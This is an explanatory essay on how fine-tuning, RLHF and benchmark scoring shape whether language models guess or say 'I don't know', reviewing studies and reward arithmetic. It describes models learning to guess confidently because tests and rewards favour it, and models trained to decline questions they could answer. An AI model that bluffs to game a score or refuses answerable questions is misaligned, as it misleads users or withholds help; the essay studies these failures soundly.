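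Forgetting is now the better explanation for the accuracy losses that Gekhman's group reported in 2024, and Gekhman is an author of both papers. But this doesn't refute the mismatch argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, while the mismatch argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Their controlled training sets also had no examples of "I don't know", so the experiments couldn't show whether training on unknown facts makes a model less likely to say it. And a model could learn to guess about strange identifiers without changing how it handles ordinary names.

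### What models do with unfamiliar questions

A more direct test is to look at the questions a model can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the idea that a model has trouble connecting an unfamiliar training question to its particular answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions are like in general. The best single response to all of them is

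$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar. In the 100-question example, the blind guess is to abstain 20% of the time and otherwise make something up.

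One experiment tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. The target answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. When the targets were spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards an even four-way split.

They also fine-tuned three versions of the model on trivia questions. The first, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second, trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, abstained more as the questions became less familiar. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but these weren't tied to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained at about the same rate on all questions. So if a labeler's gaps in knowledge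 have little to do with the model's, the labeler's "I don't know" answers teach the model how often to abstain but not when.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. On a four-option question about which the model knows nothing, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining earns −3, but worse if it earns 0. As questions became less familiar, the model that got −3 for abstaining guessed, and the model that got 0 abstained. Both began as supervised models that already abstained about half the time on the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the time on trivia, so reinforcement learning did not have to produce abstention from scratch.

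Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess blindly when scoring unfamiliar answers. They trained some to recognise correct answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. If they were all incorrect, it gave low scores. High scores are the more dangerous error, because reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for inventing things.

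The researchers measured the consequences by training Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. They wanted to give +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, but checking every answer during training would have been too slow, so a reward model predicted the score. One reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which could include facts that Llama 2 hadn't learned. Another learned from Llama 2's own answers. Since most of what Llama 2 wrote about unfamiliar subjects was false, this reward model learned to give such claims low scores.

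| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row also stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model, so it didn't improve just by writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The other wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

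Unlike in ordinary RLHF, an automatic fact-checker supplied the labels in this experiment, but the same mismatch could arise in ordinary RLHF. A labeler may prefer an answer because it contains a detail the labeler knows to be true. If the reward model can't recognise the detail as true, it may learn to reward unfamiliar details in general.

### Copying a stronger model

The answers in a fine-tuning dataset often come from a stronger model, and these too can contain facts that the model being trained hasn't learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained such models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on conversations that people had shared online.

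The imitators became less accurate on Natural Questions after training, although their answers looked impressive at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the original LLaMA model's outputs and in 98% after training, the same as for ChatGPT.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
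| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The mismatch argument predicts a more confident tone with fewer correct answers, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between chatty training data and the benchmarks, and they didn't test which facts each base model already knew. The narrower dataset also came from ChatGPT, yet it raised accuracy by 5 and 7 points. It may have taught the models to state facts they already knew in the format the test required.

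Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, because fine-tuning on new knowledge can teach a model to guess. Many developers still imitate them. Tülu 3, for example, used answers from GPT-4o. Meta was more cautious with Llama 3 and, according to Gekhman and colleagues, made sure that the fine-tuning examples matched what the model had learned in pre-training.

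In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled test that the earlier imitation study lacked. They took 3,468 ordinary prompts with crowd-sourced answers and split each answer into separate claims. They then asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five different questions about each factual claim, twice each. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions elicited it and no more than two elicited a contradiction. About 79% of the claims passed. Another language model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

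The researchers asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims made by the model trained on the original answers and 56% of those made by the model trained on the rewritten ones. But the second model declined 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many supported claims (2,561 compared with 5,061). The first model had made things up about nearly all the people the second declined to write about.

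Some of those refusals could have come from the refusals in the rewritten data. To rule this out, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the share of factual claims in the answers that were known.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
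| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet they almost stopped refusing once the answers contained claims that the base model didn't know. This fits the "blind guess" idea, in which a model learns to refuse unfamiliar questions if unfamiliar material appears only in questions that get a refusal, but learns to answer them if such material also appears in confident answers. Forgetting could explain a rise in errors but not easily such a drop in refusals, so this is probably the best evidence so far for the mismatch argument. However, it comes from one small model and one dataset, and the answers also contained fewer claims when more of the claims were unknown.

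Becker and colleagues also tried an existing method that, for questions requiring knowledge, trains on the base model's own answers without checking them. It didn't help, and only 34% of the claims in the resulting biographies were supported. Training on a model's own text may protect old abilities, but some of that text is made up, and copying it reinforces the model's tendency to make things up.

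### Whether the cure has to be reinforcement learning

Researchers can estimate what a model knows by questioning it many times before fine-tuning. Gekhman's group collected 170 answers per question, and Kang's group collected 12 per question on trivia. When the right examples were then labeled "I don't know", supervised fine-tuning taught models to abstain mostly on unfamiliar questions. Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning therefore now seems too strong, since it relied on the claim that nobody knows what a model knows, and so nobody can keep unfamiliar facts out of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning isn't sufficient on its own either, because Kang's model learned to guess when abstaining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer.

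Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method that relies on an external score. Sampling a model's answers, checking them and relabelling the questions it gets wrong comes close to that. The part of his claim that still holds is that the training signal has to depend on what the particular model can answer. Demonstrations written without reference to the model don't provide such a signal. Reinforcement learning does so automatically, because it scores the model's own answers.

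Reinforcement learning also has a practical advantage for long answers, because the reward can subtract points for each false claim. To correct a biography by relabelling, someone has to write a new version that leaves out only the facts the model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues automated this rewriting but say it needs to become more efficient before developers can use it on large datasets.

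Schulman proposed using both methods. Behaviour cloning would teach the model how to express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, and reinforcement learning would teach it when to do so. Results from the published versions of OLMo 3 are consistent with this. Becker and colleagues found that it declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%, while the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 and then fell to 4,860. But each stage also used different data, and on a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

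One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, the supervised model made things up less often than the RLHF models. Those results covered tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts, so they don't bear on Goldberg's argument about answering from memory. They do show that RLHF doesn't automatically make a model more truthful. Schulman similarly said in his talk that RLHF depends on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers may lack the information to check a claim. A reward model trained on rankings is also poor at measuring how much better one answer is than another, so it may not penalise a confident falsehood much more than an honest "I don't know".

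## How a reward decides between guessing and saying "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain. In reinforcement learning, the better choice depends on the model's chance of being right and on three rewards: $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer. A developer who uses an automatic check can set these rewards directly, but in RLHF they result from the labelers' comparisons.

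### The break-even confidence

If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering earns $pc + (1-p)w$ on average and abstaining earns $a$. Answering is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

The fraction is how far the reward for abstaining lies from the reward for a wrong answer towards the reward for a correct one. If it lies 60% of the way, the model must be more than 60% sure of its answer for guessing to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Doubling all three rewards, or adding ten to each, leaves the fraction unchanged.

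Kang's group gave +2 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong one. On that scale, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 3/5, or 0.6. With +1, 0 and −1, the threshold is 0.5. Many tests and training programs give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which puts the threshold at zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

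A hypothetical set of 100 questions shows how this affects a model's answers. The model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 55% on another 20, 30% on another 20 and 10% on the last 20.

| Rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 49 | 11 | 40 |
| 2, 0, −3 | 0.6 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

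The model's knowledge is the same in every row. The second row has 8 fewer correct answers and 32 fewer wrong ones than the first.

The rule assumes that the model can roughly estimate its chance of being right. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought language models seem able to do this, at least for simple questions. The rule also assumes that the model maximises only reward, whereas RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which makes the change from guessing to abstaining gradual. Suppose a model initially answers a certain kind of question 95% of the time and would be right on half of them. On the +2, 0, −3 scale, each guess loses 0.5 on average. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.5, the target formula from earlier multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, reducing them from 19 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The best policy under the penalty therefore still guesses 87% of the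 time, although abstaining every time would maximise reward.

### What comparisons reveal about the cost of an error

Schulman's complaint that rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another needs a little qualification, because Bradley–Terry scores do have gaps between them. But the size of a gap depends on how consistently labelers agree, not on how much an error matters. If 95% of labelers prefer a tidy list to an untidy one, the gap is ln 19, or 2.94. If only 60% prefer a correct drug dose to a wrong one, because many don't notice the error, the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41.

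The same arithmetic gives a threshold for abstaining. The percentages here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose labelers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, so that $c - a = \ln 9 = 2.20$. Suppose they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time, so that $a - w = 0.41$. The threshold is then

$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + 2.20} \approx 0.16,$$

and on the 100 questions the model makes 25 errors and abstains 20 times. If the labelers catch errors and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 2.94/(2.94 + 2.20), about 0.57. The model then makes 2 errors and abstains 60 times.

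Suppose that a labeler who spots an error picks "I don't know" 95% of the time, while one who misses it thinks the answer is correct and picks "I don't know" only 10% of the time. The 60% figure then corresponds to catching about 59% of errors. If labelers catch fewer than 47%, they choose the wrong answer over "I don't know" more often than not, so the threshold drops below zero and the reward favours guessing on every question.

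Checking answers for errors is slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each short biography of a well-known person, and 505 biographies cost roughly $2,000 to check. Long answers are harder to judge because most of them mix true and false statements. Schulman gave the extreme example of one mistake in 100 lines of code. A labeler comparing two such programs gives a single verdict that covers all 100 lines.

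### Labelers and hedged answers

So far labelers have only failed to notice errors. They may also dislike the wording of uncertainty itself, which would lower $a$ directly.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the comparison datasets behind it. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of X?" and the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that labelers prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time.

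The labelers' choices showed only a mild dislike of hedging, whereas the reward model penalised it severely. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons labelers chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so labelers didn't favour that either. Some of the gap between their choices and the reward model's scores may come from the test, which used unfinished sentences unlike anything a labeler would have compared. The labelers' dislike of hedging may also be partly justified, if models hedge more often in answers that are bad for other reasons.

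Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The base and supervised versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they stressed their certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Readers treat an unhedged answer as a confident one, so a model that has merely stopped hedging sounds confident to them. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants trivia questions with the first words of an AI system's answer. Participants relied on the system nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening, about as often as after "I'm certain". After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

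Hedged answers may also be worse answers, so *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied assertiveness deliberately to isolate its effect. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF passes this bias on to models. If it does, a confident tone raises an answer's reward and makes its errors less likely to be penalised.

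### Why a model fitted to text makes errors

RLHF starts from a model that already makes things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it would do so even if every sentence in its training data were true. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

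The argument turns a language model into a judge of truth. Let $E$ be the set of plausible false statements and $V$ the set of true ones. Call a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and try this rule on a mixture that is half true statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts some share $s$ of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they take up at least a share $s$ of what the model writes.
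- It rejects some share $r$ of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about the same share $r$ of its own text also has probabilities below the cut-off. True statements can fill little of that space when there are far fewer of them than false ones, so false statements must fill the rest.

The model's rate of false output is therefore at least about $s + r$. The judge's error rate on the mixture is $(s + r)/2$, which gives

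$$\text{false output} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration at that one cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

The bound matters for facts like birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern connects a name to a date, so nobody can tell whether a birthday is right if it never appeared in the data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such cases come up using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction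 terms from this figure. With perfect calibration, they reduce it to about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate above zero.

Models also make errors when a pattern exists but they are too weak to use it. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and found one.

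Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answers from a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. But it fits its training text badly, so training a model to fit text doesn't produce such a program. Behaviour cloning minimises the same kind of loss on labelers' answers, so the theorem also covers it if we generously assume that all the demonstrations are true. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can move a model away from calibration, with good or bad results.

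### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because of the tests developers use to measure progress. When a test gives credit only for right answers, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore score below an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score an abstention below a fair answer containing invented details.

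Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ into the instructions of the main benchmarks. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Putting these into the threshold formula gives

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t,$$

so a model gains by answering exactly when it is more than $t$ sure. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. Several national exams penalise wrong answers in a similar way, including India's JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. Stating the target matters because a single model can then be the best at every target, by abstaining more as the target rises. With an unstated penalty, developers would have to guess how cautious to be.

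The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A benchmark score doesn't enter the training gradient, so it can influence a model only through what developers do to improve the score, such as choosing data, setting rewards and deciding which version to release. Kalai and colleagues support the diagnosis with a proof about grading and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't test whether changing a benchmark changes the models. Labelers' dislike of hedging is a separate cause. Even if every leaderboard adopted confidence targets, a reward model that scores hedges at −1.86 would still discourage hedging.

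A model could also learn to respect stated targets in tests and guess as usual everywhere else, because real users don't add a penalty scheme to their questions. Another limitation, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories. A biography may contain one minor error or ten serious ones, and a model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

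### What happened to hallucination in practice

Early evidence on whether RLHF reduces false claims is mixed. InstructGPT's RLHF models made things up more often than its supervised model on tasks such as summarisation, but Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and similar methods with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that most labelers recognise a popular myth, but far fewer check a summary line by line against its source.

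GPT-4, from 2023, is the standard example of reinforcement learning making calibration worse. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and that they matched much less well after reinforcement learning. The training objective accounts for this. Suppose that on some questions option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. If the model is trained to copy the correct answers, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6. If it is instead rewarded only for being right, its average reward is highest when it always picks A. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ to a model that starts at 0.6 gives about 0.92. The model may still have the information that A is right 60% of the time, but its output probabilities no longer show it.

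In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues tracked factual accuracy through each stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then used DPO on preferences for answers that follow instructions well. An automatic checker counted the true and false claims in the model's biographies of 183 people.

| Model | Claims that were true | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
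|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted with examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After ordinary DPO as well | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's RLHF model | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Each claim in a biography is a separate guess, so the threshold rule applies to it too. Ordinary DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography, so only about 30% of the net addition was true. When a reward favours detail and rarely penalises mistakes, the threshold for including another claim is low. The answers still became more helpful by the usual standard, as GPT-4 Turbo chose them over the supervised model's 73% of the time.

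FLAME changes both training stages for questions that call for facts. It replaces the human answers to those questions with the base model's own, and it adds preference pairs ranked by a fact-checking program. This kept the gain in helpfulness and produced 6.5 fewer false claims per biography than ordinary training. Ordinary DPO had mixed effects on two other test sets, raising the share of claims that were true from 38.6% to 41.6% on one and lowering it from 54.4% to 52.9% on the other. The supervised model itself was the judge in the ordinary DPO stage, so only the Llama 2 Chat row reflects human preferences, and Meta's training differed in many other ways.

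A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that training a model to prefer true answers isn't enough if the truths are unfamiliar to it. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own unaided attempts. The share of its claims that were true fell to 23.5%, from 39.1% for the base model. When a fact-checker instead chose between pairs of the model's own answers, the share rose to 41.6%.

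Tian and colleagues used that last approach throughout, and found that their 7-billion-parameter models had error rates 53% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The comparison favours their models because they trained them specifically for those two tasks. They also tried a method that needs no reference documents. A program turned each claim into a question and sampled 20 answers from the base model, assuming that a claim is more likely to be true if the model keeps giving the same answer. This worked less well than checking against Wikipedia, but on medical questions it still produced more true claims and fewer false ones than supervised fine-tuning.

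Comparisons that favour the answer with the higher share of true claims set a fairly strict threshold for adding another claim. If eight of ten claims in a biography are true, an eleventh raises the expected share only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. A model can therefore learn caution from comparisons when the judge checks facts, and the problem in ordinary RLHF is what labelers reward.

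### When an automatic check gives no credit for abstaining

Replacing labelers with a program doesn't solve the problem if the program rewards only correct answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. They then gave the models problems with no solution, such as ones with a necessary number deleted, and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

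Refusals fell for all four models. On one set of human-written problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. We would expect this drop with a threshold of zero. Every training problem had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same model now declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable problems, while its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90% to 85%. Two of the other models improved about as much. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

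The new reward still gives 0 for "I don't know" on a problem that has a solution, even if the model has no idea how to solve it. If $u$ is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and $q$ is the model's chance of solving an answerable one, the model gains by answering when $(1-u)q > u$. When the model is sure that a solution exists, $u$ is zero and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. The reward therefore teaches a model to recognise unanswerable problems, which is different from recognising its own ignorance.

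Shi and colleagues also claim that the training carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on these questions rose from 1% to 94%. But all five of their answerable test sets were maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

### Scores on a test that subtracts for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues took up Kalai's argument in *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025), a benchmark they built for the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models can't search for answers and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is 0.5. The result is scaled to run from −100 to 100. A separate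 "hallucination rate" measures how many of the questions a model didn't get right were answered wrongly, as a share.

Only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, which works out to an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining questions, so its index works out higher, at about −6.

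Scores have risen considerably since then. Around the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with a score of 33. After GPT-6 Astra's release in September, its rankings had that model first at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 43. Subtracting a model's index score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly, which shows where the improvement came from.

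| Model | When | Correct | Wrong (calculated) | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | about 49% (calculated) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 (calculated) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | around spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | about 86% (calculated) | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | September 2026 or soon after | 67% | 24% | about 73% (calculated) | 43 |

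The newer models in the table score higher mainly because they have more knowledge. When they don't get a question right, they still usually give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of those answers may have been worth giving, since under this scoring a model should answer whenever its confidence is at least 55%. But the table suggests that a penalty for errors won't necessarily make models abstain more, because a developer can also raise the score by adding knowledge. The table also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other training.

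In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the autumn list, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question, and the rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

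## When training makes a model decline too often

Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. It is harder to measure than hallucination, because "I don't know" reads the same whether or not the model had the answer. Researchers therefore test what a model knows, train it, and then check which of the known questions it now declines. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sort the results roughly like this:

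| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known before training** | Useful answer | Forgotten fact | Over-abstention |
| **Unknown before training** | Lucky guess or new fact | Hallucination | Justified abstention |

### What counts as too much

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and a developer trains three versions of it. Version A answers all 100. Version B declines 40, including 10 it could have answered correctly. Version C declines 68, including 30 it could have answered correctly.

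| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | −100 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 68 | 30% | 28 | 22 |

Each column of scores has a different winner. A is best if the penalty for an error is less than a third of a point, B if it is between a third of a point and 2.5 points, and C if it is higher. C's caution would be annoying in a trivia game but might be right for questions about drug doses.

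Some measures of over-abstention implicitly penalise errors. One is the "truthful rate", which adds correct answers to justified refusals. A, B and C get 60, 80 and 68. This is always 40 points above the score with a one-point penalty for errors, because 40 questions were unknown, so the ranking is the same.

An and Xu's measure has two parts. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions that it answers correctly. For abstaining, precision is the share of refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of unknown questions that it declines. They combine each pair into an F1 score,

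$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and then combine the two F1 scores with the same formula. B gets 0.83 for answering and 0.75 for abstaining, or 0.79 overall. C gets 0.65 and 0.70, or 0.68 overall. A never abstains, so its overall score is zero. This measure also gives a needless refusal and a false answer equal weight, which won't suit every use.

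### Copying "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of the relabelling that Gekhman's group used. The base model answers each training question once, and the question counts as uncertain if the answer is wrong. In the main version, the training text always contains the true answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A simpler variant replaces the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know."

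With the simpler variant, LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. It got about 4% of all questions right, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. Many of the refusals may have been reasonable, since the base model scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of, is more revealing. The variant answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right, which is 38% of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning got 64% right. The labels were based on the base model, which got only 38% right before fine-tuning, so they marked as uncertain many questions that the model could have learned to answer. The variant still scores slightly higher (32 against 27) if a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, because it made so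 few errors.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared copying with preference-based training on the same questions. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question and a fixed refusal sentence to each unknown one.

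For DPO and PPO, they first fine-tuned the model on half of this data, then made preference pairs from the other half. The pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. PPO used a reward model trained on these pairs. The figures are percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Truthful rate | Truthful rate on Natural Questions |
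|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |

The model knew 45% of the TriviaQA questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it declined to answer about 43% of the questions it knew, or 19% of the whole set. DPO and PPO recovered many of these answers, probably because the preference pairs mark refusing a known question as the worse answer, while the demonstrations contain no examples of this mistake.

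But the models trained on preferences also answered more questions they should have declined. On Natural Questions, where about 75% of the questions were unknown, supervised fine-tuning had the higher truthful rate. Preference training seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general, which helps most when it can answer many of the questions correctly.

The ten-out-of-ten rule also favours caution. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, the rule still labels the question unknown, and the truthful rate counts a refusal as correct. The break-even formula favours answering such a question unless the penalty for an error is more than nine points. Some refusals that the table counts as justified would therefore be over-abstention for most users.

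When Cheng and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tended to decline many questions it could answer, so they used the last checkpoint instead. Choosing the checkpoint that best copies the example answers may therefore yield an overly cautious model.

### Labels from the wrong model or the wrong questions

Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of "I don't know" labels that they had made for other models, one for Mistral and one for Baichuan. Both sets contained many refusals.

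| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% |

When trained on Baichuan's labels, Llama 2 declined to answer about four fifths of the questions it knew. This is the same error as in the earlier 100-question example, where a model copied a labeler who knew less than it did. A developer could also cause it by reusing an old dataset of refusals to train a newer, more knowledgeable model.

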